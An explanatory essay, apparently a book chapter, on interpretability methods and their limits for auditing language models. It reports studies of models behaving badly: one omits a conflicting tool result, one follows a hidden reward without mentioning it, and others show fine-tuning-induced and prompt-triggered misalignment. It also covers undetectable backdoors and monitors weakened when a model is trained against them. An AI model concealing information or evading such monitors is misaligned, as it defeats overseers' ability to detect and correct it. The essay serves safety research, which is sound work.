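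Training does not label the feature "bridge", however. A person or another language model has to read the passages that activate the feature most strongly and propose a description. Researchers also label features by the output tokens that their directions make more likely. Either way, the label is a hypothesis, and researchers should test it on passages that were not used to choose it.

In practice an auditor gets many features at once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran 50 general-purpose prompts through versions of Llama 3.3 70B and took the 50 most active features at layer 50 for each token. They then had a language model judge whether each token's features shared a theme, and discarded the tokens whose features didn't.

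Circuit tracing estimates how features work together to produce a single answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt and use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, much as the credits above divided up one unit's output. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and estimated effects as arrows.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) drew such a graph to explain an odd answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the model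 called the tool. When the model wrote its final answer, attention drew on both the earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on the earlier one. The graph explains this transcript well, but its arrows are estimates and apply only to this prompt.

### Readouts in words

The unembedding matrix turns a model's final activations into scores for tokens. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. This takes very little compute, but it relies on every layer encoding information in the same way as the final layer, and the output for early layers is often meaningless.

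Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to a general audience on 6 July. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case of how much each number in the final list changes when each number in an intermediate list changes slightly. The researchers compute it for 1,000 prompts and average over the prompts and over the current and later tokens:

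$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Gurnee and colleagues read an activation at layer $\ell$ by multiplying it by $J_\ell$, rescaling it and applying the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The gradients in $J_\ell$ are averaged over many prompts because those from a single prompt mix what the model generally tends to output with what it is about to output in that context. This method produces a list of words that the activation would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to output at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable.

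The new lens's developers report that it agrees closely with the logit lens in the last few layers and gives readable output at depths where the logit lens fails. The tuned lens, which learns its correction by imitating the model's final output, tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. These comparisons are the developers' own, although they also say that the plain logit lens captures much of the same structure. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

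A ranked list of single words can't express "the user is probably a nurse", so researchers also train language models to read activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model on a variety of tasks in which it receives activation vectors and answers questions about them in ordinary language. They report that it also works in settings unlike those it was trained on. But the training requires examples with known answers, and a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" hints at the answer.

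A natural-language autoencoder needs neither known answers nor a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the motive for building one: the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

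$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert_2^2,$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. If the description omits something about the activation, the reconstructor has to guess it, and the error tends to rise.

The researchers trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. The score does not measure readability, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions,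 or translating them into French, before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the descriptions often include invented details about the prompt.

### Checking a reading by intervention

An accurate description of an activation can still leave its role in the model's behaviour unclear. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour of another model, either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. Predictors that could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE did no better than predictors with only the transcript. The tools' outputs nearly always described both what was edited and the behaviour, but an automated judge found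 a direct statement of cause and effect in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues established the right answers by editing the prompts and running the models again. This causal experiment needs only black-box access. It can show that a phrase in the prompt mattered, but not which internal step mediated the effect. To identify that step, a researcher has to change the activations.

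In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, took the difference in activations between contrasting pairs of prompts and added it at every token in layer 40 of their Llama models. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. This method doesn't require choosing a direction.

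The two-number probe shows how an ablation works. The flagged activation was (1, 2), and its component along (−1, 3) is (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting that component leaves (1.5, 0.5), which scores 0, so the probe no longer flags it. The arithmetic guarantees this score, so the experiment tests whether the model still deceives when it finishes its answer from the altered activation.

A large enough disturbance of any kind can change a network's answer, so the researcher also needs a control of equal size in an unrelated direction. Here she could add (1.5, 0.5), which has the same length as the part she removed but is perpendicular to the probe's direction. The activation becomes (2.5, 2.5) and still scores 5. If the ablation stops the deception and the control doesn't, the direction matters. With 8,192 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so researchers can draw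 several controls at random. The control doesn't rule out a mislabelled direction. If the probe detects talk of money instead of deception, the ablation may change the answer because it removes information about money.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder's descriptions by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activations at a single token of the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Because the edit only reversed the meaning of the reward,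 the effect is hard to explain as a push towards particular words. The setting is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Researchers can also test what parts of a network do by switching them off. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. It named the concept in 54% of trials. They then switched off 1% of the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in the layers they were studying, choosing heads that seemed to pass such concepts along, and the rate fell to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in those layers didn't reduce the rate.

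### Testing the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues intervened in this way on readings from the Jacobian lens in most of their experiments. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

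The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained a trace of "8". To check, the researchers compared how deep in the model swapping the middle concept and swapping the answer each took effect. Swapping the middle concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The model also uses a single direction for several purposes. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

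These experiments also show that only a small part of what a probe detects may matter for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues built difference-of-means probes for the unstated intermediate steps, then split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the part that the lens reads.

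The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that verbalizable representations play a similar functional role, but take no position on whether models have experiences. They also found that much of a model's processing bypasses these representations. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor who saw "Spanish" in the lens could correctly infer that the model had identified the language, but would be wrong to conclude that this representation kept it writing in Spanish.

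## Why large networks are hard to inspect

A researcher who traces how a model connects spinning webs to a spider's 8 legs has explained how it processes one sentence. To assess the whole model, she would have to interpret behaviour that nobody has singled out in advance. The methods are hard to apply at that scale, partly because of how networks seem to store information.

### Three features in two numbers

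Suppose a network has only two numbers per token but needs to represent three features. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

To read how strongly a feature is active, the network takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, as a probe does. The dot product of $d_1$ and $d_2$ is 1 × (−½) + 0 × (√3/2) = −0.5, and the other two pairs also give −0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this overlap interference. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5 although neither is present. A ReLU removes this interference by replacing the negative readings with zero.

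| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, the readings are half what they should be, and with all three active, the features cancel out. Adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the activation, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same two numbers as strengths of 3, 2 and 2. A researcher who sees only the activation can't tell which set of strengths produced it.

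The arrangement therefore suits features that are rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to fit five features of unequal importance into two numbers. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon.

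A large model has room for many more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01. But these overlaps add up, and if a hundred other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with the reading of any one feature is typically about 0.1.

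Superposition makes activations harder to read and to edit. In the triangle, the first number rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two, so it has no clear meaning on its own. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Editing is harder because ablating one feature can damage another. If only feature 2 is active and a researcher removes the part of the activation that lies along feature 1's direction, the reading for feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 was absent.

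How well superposition describes large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks but call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved that when a toy network uses nearly all its capacity, its features fall into groups and compete for room only within their own group. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic units doesn't prove superposition, because they can also arise in networks that have enough room for every feature.

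### What sparse autoencoders miss

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a good enough dictionary of directions should separate the features that are mixed together in individual neurons. Existing sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries, reconstruct activations only partly, and the usual measure of reconstruction can understate how much they miss.

That measure is the share of variance explained. It misleads when activations vary enormously along one direction and little along the others. Suppose the total variance is 1,000, of which 999 lies along one direction. An autoencoder that captures this direction perfectly and misses a third of everything else still scores 99.97%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the general rule: if the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the score understates the error in the remainder by a factor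 of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

On the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, roughly 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Across the models in the study, standard autoencoders with 64 active features failed to explain between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Letting that direction bypass the autoencoder reduced this error by about a third on Qwen, but by less than 5% on the other models.

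A third of the variance may not be a third of what matters. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a probe's variance had most of the effect on the answer. A more direct test replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction and measures how much its predictions suffer. Barez and colleagues give the usual score, which can be written as

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

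where each $L$ is the model's average prediction error, with the activations wiped out, reconstructed or left alone. If these errors are 10, 2.4 and 2.0 nats, the score is 95%. Yet a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. Wiping out the activations does so much damage that a mediocre reconstruction looks good beside it.

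Whether a larger dictionary would help depends on what is missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of the error consists of ordinary feature directions that the autoencoder never learned. If so, a larger dictionary, or one trained on a narrower subject, could recover them. But Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that networks represent some things in ways that no single direction captures, and a larger dictionary would help less with those.

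The sparsity penalty also causes omissions, because it penalizes two active features more than one. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that stays off for the word "short" because the dictionary's separate feature for "short" already includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Similarly, an auditor who watches a "deception" feature could miss a common type of lie that has its own feature.

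Chance also affects what a dictionary contains. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights often share fewer than half their features. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Safety auditors are often looking for something rare, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has none.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

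The logical operation XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so someone who can see inside the network should be able to tell which one it uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the field's standard criteria often can't settle this. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign every unit in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

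They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. For each, they searched for groups of units where swapping activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this causal test, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

The number of circuits exaggerates the disagreement, because a working circuit with a harmless spare connection added counts as a new circuit. Such near-duplicates don't explain why two different algorithms both passed a test designed to identify the right one.

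The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, so the toy results may overstate the problem for language models, which learn many tasks. But the last few layers alone of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

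Experts can also disagree about a small network they have studied closely. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete.

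An engineer who only wants to control a model's behaviour in familiar cases can use any explanation that lets her do so. A safety assessor has a harder task because she wants to know how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and two explanations that fit every test so far may give different predictions for the next input. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or to give causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter.

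### Compute and labour

Circuit tracing on language models often relies on cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries whose features can affect several layers. According to Barez and colleagues, training them for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, and training them for far larger frontier models is still infeasible. The compute required rises steeply with depth because each feature needs a separate direction for its own layer and every later one. A 40-layer model has 820 combinations of a feature's layer and a layer it can affect, and an 80-layer model has 3,240.

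Simpler inspection tools can be applied to large networks. Gao and colleagues have trained sparse autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Anthropic trained a natural-language autoencoder for Opus 4.6. But a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features is fitted to one model's activations, so a developer has to pay to train another for each new model.

At one minute per feature, a person would need 250 working years to label the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one medium-sized model. If the full total is nearer a billion, labelling them all would take more than 8,000 working years. The labels would still not show how features work together, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion possible pairs.

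Researchers therefore use language models to label the features. In the pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, a second model then checks each label by predicting, from the label alone, how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label scores. This saves nearly all the human labour, but if the labelling model consistently misreads some kind of feature, it may repeat the same mistake across millions of features that no person will check.

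Many recent language models also use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. A router that picks 8 out of 256 experts has about 400 trillion possible combinations per layer. Routing also complicates causal tests, because when a researcher patches an activation, later routers may send the token to different experts. She then can't easily separate the effect of her change from the effect of the new route.

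### Explanations that would fit any network

In the 2010s, researchers often explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that explains how a network reaches its answer should change drastically when the weights are randomized. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but some popular methods kept producing almost the same picture. These methods behaved much like edge detectors, tracing the outline of the object in the photograph. Their maps seemed convincing because people would expect a good classifier to use the same parts of the image.

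Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia language models of many sizes and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as those trained on the real models, and automatic descriptions predicted their features about as well. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network tends to respond in a similar way each time the word "bridge" appears, which is enough for an autoencoder to find a "bridge" feature and for a labeller to name it.

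Trained models may contain features that random ones lack, but a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found them. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring how abstract features are, since a random network is unlikely to have developed abstract concepts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the autoencoder instead of the model. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the dictionary's directions or the weights that detect features stay frozen at random values. If a frozen version matches a trained one on some measure, a good score on that measure can't show that training found directions the model uses.

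Methods that describe activations in words need similar controls. Barez and colleagues cite a report by Li and colleagues (2026) that a system can solve the standard benchmarks for such methods without access to the model's internals. A fluent language model can guess a good deal from context, so a correct description does not show that the method read the activations.

Causal tests are harder to pass by luck. The result of the spider-to-ant swap, for example, only makes sense if the network has learned something about animals. Some methods score how much each internal part of a network matters. Barez and colleagues propose checking how closely those scores match the effects of altering the parts. They warn that without such checks, the field rewards explanations for being persuasive.

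### A limit that better tools cannot remove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for someone else can hide an undetectable backdoor in it. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a practical amount of time.

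The black-box result applies to any machine learning model. The developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect through queries alone. The white-box result applies only to specific algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. For these, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

Under its assumptions, the white-box theorem rules out a practical inspection procedure guaranteed to find every backdoor in every type of model. It doesn't cover a language model trained in the usual way, or establish that flaws which arise by accident can be equally hard to find. Since the black-box theorem applies to all models, the two results together limit testing more than they limit inspection.

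Concealment may occur even when the developer is honest. Researchers have found that training a model against a monitor of its internals can make the monitor less effective, and Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyze.

### The dispute over what inspection can achieve

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is less optimistic than Amodei about Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems. In a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he doesn't expect current research paradigms to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise".

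Both could be right, since a checkup might find most problems in the models of 2027 and still fail on a deceptive system far more capable than the people checking it. Nanda also doubts black-box testing, but he complains in his post of an "isolated demand for rigor", in which people see the flaws of black-box methods and conclude that interpretability must be the one reliable route. He would keep interpretability as one safeguard among several.

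Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his position more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead" because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In the interview, Nanda says he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective.

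Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. They also note that Google DeepMind researchers deprioritised sparse autoencoders, their leading approach, in March 2025. The concept swaps of 2026 make it hard to maintain that the field has provided no insight. But these experiments explain particular answers, and they don't show that researchers can combine such explanations into an account of a whole model.

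In late 2025, Nanda's team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would work on problems that directly block safe advanced AI instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable substitutes for the real goal. It would start with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop more complex ones only when those failed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complicated techniques.

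Critics think this standard could discard useful research too early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overheads that black-box methods don't, so judging both by the same immediate results may not preserve the work that produced understanding. One reader of the original post argued that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin.

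*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers sceptics with examples of practical success. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to improved designs for another type of language model. These examples show that studying a model's internals can help engineers build more capable systems, but not that it makes systems safer.

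The researchers agree on much of the diagnosis. Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Barez and colleagues also come close to Nanda's position in their 2026 survey. They treat interpretability as one layer of defence and describe the link between understanding a model and making it safer as "largely untested". The descriptions produced by Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders contain invented details, which is a serious weakness when measured against the company's 2027 goal.

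Better algorithms and bigger budgets may reduce reconstruction error and cost, but they won't by themselves settle which of several valid explanations is right. Some researchers therefore want to build networks that are easier to read. Miller and colleagues (2026), as described by Barez and colleagues, fine-tune a language model together with its autoencoder and push the dictionary's directions towards right angles, so that each activation has only one description. This can limit how many features the network represents. In the triangle example, two numbers have room for only two directions at right angles, so a network with three features to represent has to drop one or use a third number.

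## Debugging: tracing a failure to its cause

To fix a known fault, an engineer has to locate its cause, repair it, and check that the repair holds and hasn't broken anything else. She doesn't need an account of the whole model. In ordinary software, finding the faulty line usually shows her how to rewrite it. In a neural network, the cause might be a batch of bad training examples, a direction in the activations or the wording of a prompt, and she may find it in one of these places but make the repair in another. Access to internals can therefore help with one of these three tasks, locating, repairing or checking, but not the others.

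### A feature behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with training data containing bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for the cause in the model's activations.

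Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 features whose average activation had risen, and steered the model with each one. For ten of these features, adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

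They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a villain because that makes the bad answers more likely, and the villain's other habits come with it. Steering provides causal evidence for this explanation, which would be hard to guess from the training data alone. But OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after similar training. For that model, someone could have formed much the same hypothesis by reading the chain of thought, without an autoencoder.

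Wang and colleagues repaired the misaligned GPT-4o without using the feature. They fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. This method requires permission to fine-tune the model, but it does not require reading activations. Steering away from the toxic persona also suppressed the misbehaviour, but the researchers allowed up to 10% of answers to be incoherent when they chose the steering strength, and few developers would accept that much incoherence in a product.

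Reading internals was more clearly useful as an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misbehaviour appeared only once 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. A developer watching the feature could have checked the data before the model failed any of these tests.

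Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. They call their case relatively straightforward because the fault was known and easy to provoke, and only a brief period of fine-tuning separated the two versions they compared.

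Later work supports the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that such experiments need matched random controls because features in superposition overlap.

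### Checking the repair

A model repaired in this way can pass the usual tests and still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat, far more than the 120 examples in the OpenAI repair. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training data, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model not trained on the insecure code.

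That is little remaining misalignment, but mixing good and bad data from the start left much more. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

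Dubiński and colleagues exposed these faults with black-box tests, but they chose their prompts knowing what the bad training data looked like, which in practice is outside-the-box access. An auditor who had the weights but no training records would have had little reason to try prompts about fishing trips.

The toxic persona feature might have given her one. The OpenAI team saw it rise in models that had trained on mostly good data and still passed the standard test. Dubiński and colleagues showed that models with a similar history can misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples. The feature may have been detecting this hidden fault, and researchers could test that by measuring it in a range of repaired models.

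### From activations to training data

When bad data causes a failure, the engineer still has to find the bad examples. One approach uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes these as directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues measured how far training data pointed along each direction, and found that this correlated strongly with how the model's behaviour changed when trained on that data. An engineer can use these measurements to flag harmful examples, but only for traits she has thought to look for.

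Xiao, of Caltech, and Aranguri, of the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to find faults that nobody had named in advance. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. For each pair, the researchers took the average activation over the preferred response and subtracted the average over the rejected one, giving a vector $v_d$. For test prompts that the model answered differently after this stage, they subtracted the old answer's average from the new one's, giving $v_b$. They scored each training pair by the angle between the two:

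$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}.$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the behaviour changed along the direction (3, 4). A training pair that points along (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with that direction, so it probably contributed to the change. A pair that points along (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

The researchers grouped prompts and training pairs with similar scores, then read the groups. In one group, OLMo 2 had refused harmful requests before this training stage but complied afterwards. They traced this to harmless additions such as "no more than 50 words", which led the model to comply about 7% of the time with requests it would otherwise refuse. Safety tests that pose harmful requests without such additions would miss this. Many of the training pairs in the group wrongly marked the compliant answer as preferred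 and the refusal as rejected.

To check that these pairs caused the fault, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They compared their ranking with a gradient-based ranking, a language model's ranking of how toxic each response was, and a random ranking. With nothing removed, 7.63% of responses to the test prompts were harmful.

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
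|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Language model reading the text | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Activations gave the best single result, but the language model, which used only text, achieved 87% of that improvement while removing a tenth as many pairs. Using internals therefore improved the repair modestly over reading the data. Ranking the whole dataset with internals cost about $30, compared with $500 for the language model, and it was through internals that the researchers had first noticed the fault.

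Xiao and Aranguri also checked for side effects. After they removed 30,000 pairs, scores on mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same. The model refused 9.2% of safe requests, up from 6.8%, but the difference may be noise. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead of deleting them cut harmful responses further, to 1.66%, but lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%. An engineer who measured only harmful responses would have chosen the reversal and missed the drop in mathematics.

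The repaired fault arose in a released model's normal training, which makes this work more realistic than work on planted flaws. However, Xiao and Aranguri verified the repair themselves, on copies they had retrained, and they studied one fault in one model family. The work was possible only because the Allen Institute publishes its training data. With the weights alone, they would have had no training pairs to rank or remove.

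### Comparing a model with its earlier self

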